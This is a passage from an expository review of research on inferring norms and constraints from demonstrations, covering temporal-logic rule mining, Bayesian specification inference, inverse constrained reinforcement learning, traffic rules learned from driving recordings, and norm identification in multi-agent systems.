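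The theorem does not apply to a template-based miner because the miner has a finite number of candidate rules. It can guess the strictest candidate that fits the observed behavior, then choose a looser one when new behavior violates it. This works in Gold's setting because everything the correct rule permits eventually appears. It fails in an office, where people may never climb on the refrigerator even if they are allowed to.

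Another response is to give each candidate rule a prior, which is its probability before any data arrive. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a rule given the demonstrations is proportional to

`P(rule) * P(demonstrations | rule)`

Gold's learner had to succeed whatever the teacher did. A Bayesian learner usually assumes that the demonstrations are a typical sample of what the rule permits. Suppose one rule permits 10 kinds of visit, another permits those and 10 more, and under each rule all permitted kinds are equally likely. Each visit of the first 10 kinds then doubles the odds in favor of the stricter rule, so the learner can reject a rule that permits everything. But its conclusions depend on the assumption about sampling. If two rules make the demonstrations equally probable, the learner's preference between them depends only on its prior, no matter how many demonstrations it sees.

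### Balancing fit and complexity

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, score each temporal-logic rule on how well it explains the demonstrations and on how many symbols it contains. To measure fit, they define a violation cost. This is the smallest number of time steps that someone would have to delete from a trace to make the rest satisfy the rule, with later steps counting for less. If a kitchen visitor uses a cup and leaves it dirty, deleting the step in which he uses it is enough. The lapse costs at most 1 and does not eliminate the cup rule. The score for fit is

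`violation cost of the demonstrations - violation cost of random behavior`

and lower is better. A rule that permits everything has no violation cost in either case, so it scores zero. Any rule that the demonstrators follow more closely than a random agent would scores better.

The search starts with 100 formulas and combines and alters them over 50 generations. It keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both scores, so a designer still has to choose between simple rules and those that fit better.

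Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on two small simulated problems. For each problem, a program demonstrated the behavior in three traces of ten steps. In the first problem, the agent should always be in a good state, but each attempt to reach it has only a 1 percent chance of success. The demonstrator tried at every step and succeeded once in the three traces. When the learner used only the states, 18 of 20 runs of the search returned a rule that no behavior could satisfy, because that rule fit as well as the correct one. When the learner also used the actions, all 20 runs found the correct rule. The same problem arises in learning norms when people try to comply but fail, for example when a visitor scrubs a stained cup without getting it clean.

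In the second problem, a robot was supposed to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. Every run instead returned two shorter rules, that the room is always clean and that it will always be clean at some later time. The room never became clean in the demonstrations, so the learner had inferred a goal from the steps toward it. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the shorter rules arguably better descriptions, since they lead to the same behavior. The behavior is the same when vacuuming is the only way to clean, but a robot with a broom could satisfy the shorter rules without vacuuming.

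These tests do not show that rules are better than rewards. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward function could represent the intended behavior in both problems and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find such a function faster. Their search took about nine hours on the vacuuming problem when it considered actions, although the problem has only 77 states.

### Setting a table

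*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, by Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), extended a method they introduced in 2018. Ankit Shah is a robotics researcher and neither of the Shahs mentioned earlier. Their learner builds clauses from three templates: a condition always holds, a subtask eventually happens, or one subtask comes before another. A specification joins any number of these clauses with "and". The prior includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8, and the researchers tried several priors for the order of subtasks.

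Each additional clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the whole specification, so stricter specifications become more probable as compliant demonstrations accumulate. A demonstration that violates the specification cancels about four that satisfy it. If the cup rule were the only candidate, the two dirty cups would cancel eight of the 18 compliant visits, and the remaining ten would still multiply the odds in its favor by 2^10, or about 1,000. When the researchers tried a likelihood that did not favor strictness, the learner tended to select simple specifications that contained little information about the task.

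For their main test with people, six participants set a dinner table a total of 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. The correct specification had three parts:

- Keep your wrists away from the centerpiece.
- Place every piece that the meal requires.
- Put down the large plate before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl.

The correct specification was always among the learner's five most probable ones when its prior arranged subtasks in separate chains. A prior that arranged them in branching trees led the learner to add false rules about order. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its best guess included a rule that people must put down the fork before the spoon. People had done so in all but four demonstrations, but nobody required it. Whether the learner avoided this false rule, which is much like the one about coffee and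 milk, depended on the prior.

Ankit Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90 percent between the inferred and correct specifications, measured as the number of clauses the two specifications share divided by the number that appear in either. They regard extra rules about order as harmless, because a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. This is reasonable for a robot that only sets tables, but a monitor that used the same rules would report guests for harmless differences in order, such as picking up the spoon first.

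The researchers also used labeled examples from 24 simulated air-combat exercises. An expert judged whether each exercise met three objectives. On unseen exercises, the learner scored 0.67 to 0.88 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while neural networks scored 0.48 to 0.53. But the learned specification for limiting friendly losses also included an unnecessary requirement that the strike aircraft release their weapons, only because weapon release often accompanied success.

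A more basic weakness of the doubling rule is that it assumes people with no rule to follow would satisfy each clause half the time. On this assumption, 20 visits in which nobody climbs on the refrigerator favor a prohibition by 2^20, or about a million to one.

### What people would otherwise do

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) replaces the coin toss with a model of the demonstrators' goals. The learner already knows the reward people pursue, such as a short route, and looks for prohibitions that explain why they don't pursue it more directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of method as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow.

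As in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a trace with total reward R has a probability of exp(R)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible traces. A prohibition removes some traces from this sum. If the removed traces had a total probability of p, the sum falls to (1 - p)Z, and each remaining trace becomes more probable by a factor of 1/(1 - p). For N independent demonstrations that all comply, the likelihood ratio in favor of the prohibition is therefore

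`(1 / (1 - p))^N`

If a prohibition rules out 10 percent of the behavior we would otherwise expect, 20 compliant demonstrations favor it by a likelihood ratio of (1/0.9)^20, or about 8 to 1. If it rules out only 1 percent, the ratio is about 1.2 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

A ratio of 8 to 1 is still not enough to establish a prohibition if most candidate prohibitions are false. If 1 in 100 is real, 20 compliant demonstrations raise the probability of the first prohibition from 1 percent to only about 8 percent. The table applies the same calculation to four acts in the kitchen, with invented figures for how often people would do them if no rule existed.

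| Act that nobody does | Expected share of visits without a rule | Ratio after 20 visits | Visits needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour the milk first | 50% | About 1,000,000 to 1 | 11 |
| Take the labeled bottle | 10% | 8.2 to 1 | 72 |
| Eat a colleague's lunch | 1% | 1.2 to 1 | 751 |
| Climb on the refrigerator | 0.1% | 1.02 to 1 | About 7,500 |

The method infers a rule about the bottle but not about the refrigerator only because, in the model, people want what is in the bottle and don't want to climb. An observer who thought that office workers would climb on the refrigerator in 10 percent of visits if no rule forbade it would infer a rule against climbing as quickly as the one about the bottle. Inferring a prohibition therefore depends on a model of what people would want to do if it didn't exist.

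In the first row, an observer whose model wrongly assumes that people don't care about the order of coffee and milk will find overwhelming evidence for a rule, when people are only following a habit. The third row shows a real norm that the method would take years to learn in a small office, because people are rarely tempted to break it.

Scobee and Sastry suggest building the model either by assuming a generic goal, such as minimizing time or energy, or by learning the reward from behavior recorded before the constraint existed. For norms, the second approach would require a record of similar people in a place without the norm. Recordings of people's own kitchens might help in the milk example, since people who pour coffee first at home presumably aren't following an office rule. But people follow many of the same norms at home, and this comparison would miss those.

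### Obstacles that people walk around

Even with a good model of people's goals, a learner that may choose any set of prohibitions can learn rules that are too strict, because the likelihood of the demonstrations is highest when it forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore use the same kind of search as the grid experiment with grass and rocks, adding one simple prohibition at a time until the improvement falls below a threshold.

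The first test of the method used programs that crossed a nine-by-nine grid by short routes from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. With 100 demonstrations, the learner inferred constraints that matched real ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the programs' routes didn't call for that move. The omission would not affect another agent with the same destination, but an agent heading for the top left could break the ban at once. In further tests, the learner inferred more false prohibitions when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it inferred many false prohibitions even though it matched the observed behavior closely.

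Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had estimated the walkers' preferences from walks across the same space without the obstacle. The learner divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It missed some blocked squares and marked three that were not blocked. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but probably also inferred more false prohibitions. The result is encouraging, though an obstacle on the floor is easier to infer than most norms because it changes nearly everyone's route.

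Their method also requires every demonstration to comply, a requirement that Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing in future work. One way is to assume that a norm makes violations rarer without eliminating them. Suppose people would leave half of their cups dirty without a norm and 10 percent with one. The 20 kitchen visits then favor the norm by

`(0.9/0.5)^18 * (0.1/0.5)^2`

or about 1,600 to 1. The two lapses reduce the evidence but do not destroy it. This calculation again needs an estimate of how people would behave without the norm, and now also one of how often they break it.

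### From forbidden states to general rules

People would not recognize a list of forbidden squares as a rule, even though the list is explicit. *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, a doctoral dissertation (Baert, 2025), argues for rules built from general concepts, using the example of someone learning to drive, who does not memorize every location outside the road. A rule against driving off the road is easier to check than thousands of forbidden positions, and it also applies to roads the learner has never seen.

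*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) learns such rules by combining constraint inference with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover one set of examples and exclude another. The learner first works out the best way to do the task without constraints. It then looks for something that this strategy includes and the demonstrators avoid, and marks it as forbidden. Inductive logic programming generalizes the forbidden cases into a rule, using the demonstrators' actions as counterexamples. The learner prohibits everything the rule covers, works out a new strategy, and repeats the process. Baert and colleagues report that this produced compact rules for both the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and simulated traffic.

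Generalization makes the inference more efficient because one rule can replace many separate discoveries, but it can also spread a mistake. If the learner wrongly inferred that climbing on the refrigerator is forbidden, it might conclude that nobody may climb on anything in the kitchen, including the stepladder. A recorded visit in which someone used the stepladder would prevent this error. The method also relies on people to supply the concepts, because a learner without the concept of a road cannot state a rule about staying on it.

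A second approach does without such concepts but accepts some violations. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, train a neural network to recognize the states that demonstrators usually visit. They then train an agent without constraints and treat states that it visits but the network finds unfamiliar as probable violations. A second network, whose contents can be read as a logical formula, learns to separate these states from the others. In a simple navigation task with programs as demonstrators, the learned rule was:

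`x < 10.9 and y > 7.6`

This means that the upper left part of the map is forbidden. The overlap between the learned and real forbidden areas, divided by their combined area, was 0.86. It fell to 0.81 when 10 percent of the demonstrators ignored the constraint, to 0.67 at 20 percent and to 0.40 at 30 percent. Baert and colleagues consider the method effective up to 20 percent, but at that level a third of the combined area did not overlap. The cup rule, with lapses in 10 percent of visits, would be within the range where the method worked well, though a two-dimensional map is a much easier problem than a kitchen.

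In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) use a learner that first draws boxes around the demonstrated behavior and forbids everything outside them. It then trains an agent under these rules and deletes those that the agent almost never breaks during training. The reasoning resembles Scobee and Sastry's. If an agent pursuing its goal never runs into a rule, that rule probably does not explain why the demonstrators avoided what it forbids. In a small navigation example, this reduced six prohibitions to the one that mattered. It would also delete the refrigerator rule, unless the trained agent found climbing useful.

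### Using the rules in new settings

Learning constraints separately is most useful when the task changes. A reward inferred from demonstrations of carrying coffee to a desk may combine the goal of reaching the desk with avoiding colleagues on the way, and a robot that delivers mail can use only the avoidance. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that imitation needs new demonstrations for each new task, and suggests learning only the safety part of the behavior. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that learned rewards also transfer more efficiently if the learner explicitly accounts for safety constraints.

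Baert and colleagues measured how well the rules from their decision trees transferred. Two simulated robots, a simple "point" robot and a car with two driven wheels, had to avoid hazards while either reaching a goal or pushing a box to it. Programs provided the demonstrations. The table shows the point robot's results after training under rules from different sources. Good rules give a high reward, which measures success at the task, and a low cost, which measures contact with the real hazards.

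| Robot and task in the demonstrations | New task for the point robot | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching a goal | Reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, reaching a goal | Reaching a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | Reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

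When the task stayed the same, the rules transferred fairly well from the car to the point robot, although the cost rose by almost half. In the other direction, the car's reward fell from 15.1 with its own rules to 4.9 with the point robot's. Transfer between tasks was worse. Rules from pushing were so strict that a robot trying to reach a goal achieved almost nothing, while rules from reaching a goal were so lenient that the cost of pushing doubled. The hazards were dangerous in both tasks, so correct rules about them should have worked in both. The learned rules evidently reflected how the demonstrators did a particular task as well as the constraints. Demonstrations of several tasks might help separate the two, because behavior specific to one task is less likely to appear in all of them.

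Cho, Jang and Park (2025) report better transfer in *ILCL*, which sets two programs against each other. One searches, without fixed templates, for a temporal-logic rule that every demonstration satisfies and that the agent's behavior so far violates as often as possible. The other trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can under that rule. On four simulated tasks, the method produced fewer violations than earlier methods of learning constraints, and a rule learned from demonstrations also enabled a real robot to insert a peg into a tilted hole. However, a rule scores zero if even one demonstration violates it, so this method could not learn the cup rule from the kitchen visits.

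Constraints that are not logical rules can also transfer. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) separates the constraint from the rest of a reward. With a constraint learned from tray-carrying demonstrations, a robot safely carried a tray in settings with a T-shaped object it had not encountered before. Separating the constraint from the goal may therefore matter more for transfer than the constraint's logical form. Neither Baert and colleagues' transfer table nor Cho and colleagues' comparisons test learned rules against an ordinary inferred reward, so they cannot show that rules transfer better.

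New settings can also require exceptions. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) builds on Baert's work and uses a learner that treats rules as penalties on the reward. In simulated traffic, it learned that a car must stay on the road. The researchers then added a pothole that the car could pass only by leaving the road. The car could not continue under an absolute rule, but with penalties it learned to drive around the pothole and return. Because the rule is only a penalty, a large enough reward can also justify leaving the road where there is no pothole. The researchers also describe how a person could reject a proposed rule and direct the learner toward an exception, so that the rule itself could mention potholes.

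## Driving rules learned from recorded traffic

Many of the demonstrators described so far were programs or small groups of volunteers. Driving is a better test of whether a learner can recover real human norms, because researchers have recorded thousands of hours of it and can compare the results with written traffic law. The comparison is imperfect, since drivers often break some traffic laws and follow customs that aren't in the law.

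### Rules for choosing between plans

Many self-driving systems propose several paths the car could take over the next few seconds, then score them and pick the best. Engineers usually write the scoring rules by hand or train a neural network to do the scoring. In *FLoRA*, Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) instead learned scoring rules in temporal logic from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving. They used more than 100 hours of recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and treated all of it as correct driving.

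FLoRA starts with 83 predicates, which are basic statements about a plan or its surroundings, such as "the car is within the speed limit" or "the car is overtaking". The researchers designed them with help from a language model and checked them by hand. At each moment a predicate has a value between -1 and 1. A positive value means true, a negative value means false, and the size shows how clearly. The logical operators then become simple arithmetic:

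- "Always" takes the lowest value over the whole plan, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the predicate "no collision is near" has the values 0.6, 0.4 and -0.1 at three moments. "Always" takes the lowest value, -0.1, which is negative, so the plan breaks a rule that a collision must never be near.

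FLoRA uses smoothed versions of these operations, so it can adjust a rule gradually, as in training a neural network. Adjustable weights determine whether each predicate gets "always", "eventually" or neither. Other weights determine whether predicates are joined in pairs with "and" or "or", whether "not" goes in front of them, and how the pairs are combined. After training, the program keeps the operator with the largest weight at each point and simplifies the result into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the plan must do this". With all 83 predicates, it extracted 124 rules.

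Training adjusts the rules so that the recorded driving scores highly. Since the recordings contain no examples labeled bad, a trivial rule such as "the car is in its lane or it isn't" would score perfectly and be useless. Xiong and colleagues prevent this by making the rules stricter during training. After each batch of recordings, the program tightens every numerical threshold slightly and gives more weight to joining conditions with "and". Fitting the rules to the recordings counteracts this whenever a stricter rule would lower the recordings' score. In a test on cars following other cars, the program learned only trivial rules when the researchers removed either adjustment, and no trivial rules with their preferred settings.

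Xiong and colleagues maintain that this pressure eliminates only spurious shortcuts. That seems too optimistic, because nothing in the recordings would contradict a ban on something harmless that no recorded driver happened to do. But FLoRA maximizes an average score, so a few violations don't eliminate a rule. It could in principle learn the cup rule despite the two dirty cups.

### What the learned rules require

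FLoRA found three rules in almost every experiment.

| Learned rule | Meaning | Relation to the law |
|---|---|---|
| `G InDrivable` | Never leave the drivable area | Much the same |
| `G SafeTTC -> G Comfortable` | Unless a collision is near, don't accelerate, brake or turn hard | Partly the same, since German law forbids abrupt braking without a reason |
| `not SpeedLimit -> F Overtaking` | Exceed the speed limit only if you overtake | Adds an exception that speed limits generally lack |

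In situations where drivers seldom overtook, FLoRA sometimes learned the plain speed limit instead of the third rule. The exception therefore presumably came from drivers who sped while overtaking. If they were simply breaking the law, FLoRA turned a common violation into a permission, and more recordings of the same drivers would only reinforce the mistake. But drivers may consider it acceptable to speed briefly while overtaking, in which case the learned rule describes their norm better than the law does. FLoRA can't distinguish these cases because its data include maps, traffic lights and vehicle movements, but no horns, complaints or fines.

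The learned thresholds for comfort were close to those from an earlier user study, for example 1.1 m/s² compared with 1.23 m/s² for forward acceleration. This is some evidence that the method can recover a standard people hold, though the standard is for ride comfort. According to *TreeIRL* (2025), a paper on another driving planner, expert drivers operating a test vehicle recorded the Las Vegas data. They may drive more smoothly than the public, which could have affected the thresholds.

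### Better planning is not evidence of a norm

Xiong and colleagues tested the rules in closed-loop simulation, where each choice the car makes affects what happens next. The simulator gives a score from 0 to 1 for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules such as speed limits. When the other cars repeated their recorded movements, the learned rules scored 0.92, expert-written rules from an earlier planner scored 0.90, and a neural network scored 0.79. When the other cars reacted, the scores were 0.93, 0.91 and 0.81.

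The researchers also divided the tests into nine types of situation. Over both settings, the learned rules beat the expert rules in 11 of 18 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three. One of the losses was near pedestrians and cyclists when other cars reacted, where the learned rules scored 0.87 and the expert rules 0.89. The overall advantage held with four programs for proposing plans. These are good results for rules that nobody tuned by hand, although the researchers assumed that the planner knew where every other car would go in the next four seconds, which a real car would have to predict.

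The scores are much weaker evidence of whether the rules capture norms. A rule can improve a plan even if no driver regards it as binding, and the comfort rule is probably an example. Conversely, the simulator counts speeding as a fault, so the exception for overtaking could lower the score even if every driver accepted it. Xiong and colleagues did not ask drivers which of the 124 rules they recognized, so the rules' precision and recall as norms are unknown. Researchers could measure precision by showing drivers the plans that each rule rejects and asking whether the car did anything wrong.

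### Rules that describe a traffic jam

Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi (2021), in *Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming*, used unlabeled recordings of 5,678 vehicles on about 500 meters of Interstate 80 in California, made from 4:00 to 5:30 one afternoon in April 2005. They did not assume that the recorded driving was correct. They had each vehicle's speed and its distance from the nearest vehicle in eight directions. Their program started with 500 random formulas, then combined and altered them over 50 generations.

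The search favored "tight" formulas, which the vehicles satisfy or violate by the smallest margin on average. This rules out a speed limit of 1,000 miles per hour, which everyone obeys by a huge margin. But violating a formula by a small margin counts as much in its favor as satisfying it by a small margin. For the rule "drive slower than c", the search would minimize the average of

`|c - v|`

where v is a vehicle's speed. This average is smallest when c is the median speed, so half the vehicles would break the best speed limit. The formulas in the study combine several conditions, so the share of violations could be different for them, but tightness clearly does not measure whether anyone requires the behavior.

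One of the resulting rules requires cars to drive slower than 37.93 feet per second, or about 26 miles per hour, on an interstate highway. Another requires a driver to stay within 89 feet of the vehicle diagonally ahead. Pigozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the rules resemble the behavior of a car stuck in dense traffic, and they consider this a success. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe rush hour, but a monitor that used the same rules in light traffic, such as at midnight, would report nearly every driver.

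*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces formulas with probabilities. Its program learns a penalty for every small change in a vehicle's position and motion, using the same exponential form as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the penalty as a negative reward. Changes that recorded drivers often make therefore have a low penalty. A planner must keep the penalty below a threshold and obey limits on speed, acceleration and distance that the researchers set by hand. A soft rule like this suits behavior that varies, such as how sharply drivers slow down before a turn. But it counts common behavior as acceptable, and nobody can read it as a rule because the penalty comes from a neural network with 23 inputs.

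After training on recordings from one intersection, DRIVE never violated its soft rule on recordings from a roundabout and a highway. This result means little, because the learned cost that guided the planner also defined what counted as a violation. At the first intersection, all four planners that Geng and colleagues compared had a violation rate of zero. DRIVE violated the hand-set constraint against collisions at a rate of 4.7 percent at the roundabout and 4.6 percent on the highway, so plans that fully satisfied the learned rule could still be unsafe.

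### How often drivers break the rules

A learner that treats common behavior as acceptable needs drivers to obey most of the rules most of the time. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues tested this on four collections of recordings, including nuPlan, in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024). They cut the recordings into 11-second clips and applied several traffic rules, mainly from German law, and two measures of danger. The table gives the share of recorded road users that crossed each threshold. For the first three collections, it covers only the training portion.

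| What the road user did | Lyft | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 | DeepUrban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove faster than 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) | 4.48% | 1.32% | 6.32% | 3.01% |
| Crossed a solid line | 0.16% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Came within 1.5 m of a pedestrian at a crossing | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Came within 1.5 m of a cyclist to the side | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Was less than 2 seconds from a collision | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
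| Accelerated or braked harder than 6 m/s² | 9.57% | 1.32% | 11.66% | 0.00% |

The very high compliance in these figures is hard to interpret. The speed check uses one limit for every road, so it flags legal driving on fast roads as speeding and misses speeding in slow zones. Some apparent violations are measurement errors, such as speeds of almost 100 m/s in the Lyft data. Others may be justified. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes "rulebooks" that rank traffic rules by importance, so that a car may cross a line to avoid an obstacle.

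A low violation rate can also mean that a rule seldom applied. In nuPlan, only 0.01 percent of road users came too close to a cyclist, yet Kurenkov and colleagues also report that at least a quarter of the sideways distances they measured between vehicles and nearby cyclists were below 1.5 meters. Most road users probably never came near a cyclist and so counted as compliant. Texada's support potential avoids this problem by counting only the points at which a rule could fail.

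Researchers find a much higher rate of violations when they exclude some of the drivers to whom a rule hardly applies. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) studied recordings made in six American cities by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They excluded vehicles traveling at less than 80 percent of the speed limit because these were probably parked or in congestion. The remaining drivers strictly observed the limit only a little more than 60 percent of the time, though they rarely exceeded it by much.

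In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles on German highways against eight rules they had translated from the law and court decisions. About 78 percent of the vehicles kept to the speed limit, 63 percent kept a safe distance, and only 37 percent obeyed all eight rules.

Suppose a miner had these eight rules among its candidates and kept those that at least 90 percent of vehicles obeyed, the threshold Perracotta used for pairs of events. It would keep six rules and drop the two about speed and following distance, which are probably the most important for safety. Three of the six, including the ban on reversing and U-turns, held for every vehicle because the relevant situations never came up. Lowering the threshold to 60 percent would restore the two dropped rules, but the miner would also accept as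 rules many habits that most drivers happen to share.

### One rule, several distances

The law, common practice and safe practice can each set a different standard for the same behavior. German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, point out that the maximum braking of the vehicles is not clearly defined and can depend on the road surface. To check the rule automatically, Maierhofer and colleagues calculate the required distance as

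`v^2/(2a) - w^2/(2b) + v*t`

Here v is the speed of the following vehicle, a is how hard it can brake and t is its reaction time, while w and b are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. The assumed values are a = 10 m/s², b = 10.5 m/s² and t = 0.3 seconds, a reaction time that suits an automated car better than a person. The table compares the result with other standards when both vehicles travel at 100 km/h.

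| Standard | Required distance |
|---|---|
| German law, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds | 10 m |
| German law, with a reaction time of 1 second | 30 m |
| German rule of thumb: half the speedometer reading, in meters | 50 m |
| American recommendation: three seconds | 83 m |

The same legal sentence can thus require a distance of 10 meters or 30, depending on a number it does not specify. A driver who follows at 10 meters and needs a full second to react would hit the car ahead if it braked as hard as it could. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the rule of thumb as its standard of safety, with different assumptions about braking. Even by Maierhofer and colleagues' lenient standard, 37 percent of the vehicles were too close at some point, partly because the required distance grows quickly when a driver approaches a slower vehicle.

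Bogdoll and colleagues found that just over half of the drivers in the Waymo recordings strictly kept a three-second gap, and that almost 80 percent kept at least three quarters of it on average. A rule miner looking for a gap that about 80 percent of drivers keep would therefore infer roughly 2.25 seconds. The inferred gap would probably be shorter for drivers who were following someone, because a driver with nobody ahead counts as fully compliant.

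The miner learns what most drivers do, which matches the law only if most drivers obey it. It cannot learn the safe following distance from ordinary recordings, because following too closely rarely causes a crash and so looks the same as acceptable driving. To learn what is safe, it would need crashes and near misses labeled as failures, or a physical model such as the formula above.

The norm that drivers recognize might not match any of these standards. Bogdoll and colleagues assume that slight bending of the rules is socially accepted and strong violations are not, but they did not survey drivers. If they are right, other drivers will object to a gap of half a second but not to one of 2.5 seconds. The norm then lies somewhere between the two, at the point where drivers begin to object, and the distribution of gaps doesn't show where that is.

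### Starting from the written law

Researchers can avoid many false rules by taking the rules from the law and using data only where the law is vague. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, translated parts of the British Highway Code into logical checks on speed, following distance and priority. A model that only imitated expert driving in a simulator passed 92.9 percent of the checks. After further training that rewarded it for passing them, it passed 97.6 percent. Written rules can evidently correct faults that remain after imitation. But Dagda and colleagues chose the numerical thresholds themselves and used the same ones in training and testing, so the pass rates can't be used to judge whether they chose well.

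In *From Ambiguity to Precision*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai use data to choose numbers for traffic-rule phrases that people understand easily but a car can't apply, such as "not impede". They first sort the rules by meaning and write each one in a temporal logic that can express time limits. They fill in missing quantities from 26 regulatory documents by ten countries and organizations, and estimate a plausible range for each number from safety-critical events at six intersections in three Chinese cities. An evolutionary search then tries different values in simulations of those events and keeps the ones that work best.

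In an invented example, a car turning left must not impede oncoming traffic. The logical version of this rule might forbid the turn if an oncoming car would arrive within t seconds. The documents and recorded events might suggest a value of t between 2 and 5, and 4 might then work best in the simulations.

Shi and colleagues report that a planner using the resulting rules improved safety by over 90 percent relative to human drivers without losing efficiency or comfort. This comparison favors the planner, because the researchers had selected the human drivers' events for being dangerous. Stronger evidence is that the rules also reduced collision risk when the researchers added them to existing planners on two other benchmarks. In the group's earlier paper, *Digitizing traffic rules to guide automated vehicle trajectory planning*, Shi and Wang (2025) found that adding more safety constraints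 did not always help, and that distances that adapt to the situation worked better than fixed ones. In a later study of freeway lane changes, *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the minimum time to collision at the start of a lane change by 1.24 seconds.

This approach can't produce a rule about something the law doesn't cover, so it avoids the driving equivalent of the refrigerator rule. For the same reason, it can't discover unwritten norms. The final numbers come from what works in simulation, so they reflect safe practice more than what drivers mean by "impede". A planner that waits for a four-second gap before turning, where local drivers accept three, may be safer but impede the drivers behind it.

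Recordings could also help where written rules conflict. Esterle and colleagues found that German law gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends, and that it doesn't explicitly make the second rule an exception to the first. Recordings could show what drivers usually do when both rules apply. Researchers would still need to observe how drivers react when someone refuses to let another car in to find out what drivers think they owe each other.

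## Newcomers inferring norms in simulated communities

In a simulated community, researchers write the norms themselves and program the residents to follow them. A newcomer then joins and tries to work out the norms, and the researchers can check how many of its rules are right. They can't do this for rules learned from traffic, because nobody has a complete list of the norms that drivers recognize. In one experiment, the newcomer was a program that used Bayes' theorem to choose among listed candidate rules. In another, the newcomers were language models that described the norm in their own words.

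### Earlier norm identification

For more than 15 years, researchers who study multi-agent systems (communities of interacting programs) have worked on how newcomers can infer norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews their methods and sorts those that involve agents by whether the newcomer learns by watching others, by trial and error, or by asking. Watching is safe but may not reveal prohibitions if everyone complies. A newcomer that learns by trial and error has to break norms several times before it knows them, and methods that rely on asking are the hardest to build.

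Several early methods, by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, had the newcomer watch for signs that someone had broken a norm, such as a penalty, and infer the norm from the situation. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, objected that this is difficult and perhaps impossible when agents mostly comply. Their method needs no sanctions. It infers an agent's goal from its actions, then lists the other plans that would reach that goal. Anything that occurs in those plans but never in the observed behavior may be forbidden, and anything the agents always do may be obligatory. An extended version tolerates some violations by counting the cases for and against each norm.

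In the office kitchen example, this method would do about as well as Scobee and Sastry's. It could learn the rule about the labeled bottle without inventing one about the refrigerator, but it would also forbid pouring the milk first. Oren and Meneguzzi report two further sources of false rules. After a few observations, many coincidences look like obligations. And if every route to a place passes through somewhere forbidden, the method forbids that place as well. They consider the second error harmless because an agent that follows the rules can't reach the place anyway. They describe a trial on a simulated road network but give no figures for precision or recall.

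In *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?*, Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues (2023) describe a program that uses simulation to search for the most profitable behavior that the written rules allow, such as a scheme for avoiding tax. A legal expert judges whether selected cases are acceptable, and the program then looks for a general rule that covers the unacceptable ones. This can reveal a prohibition that no record of behavior would contain, because the program searches for tempting behavior that people may not yet have had the opportunity to try. However, the expert has to judge each selected case, and the method works only where the program can calculate what people would gain.

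### An orchard with five norms

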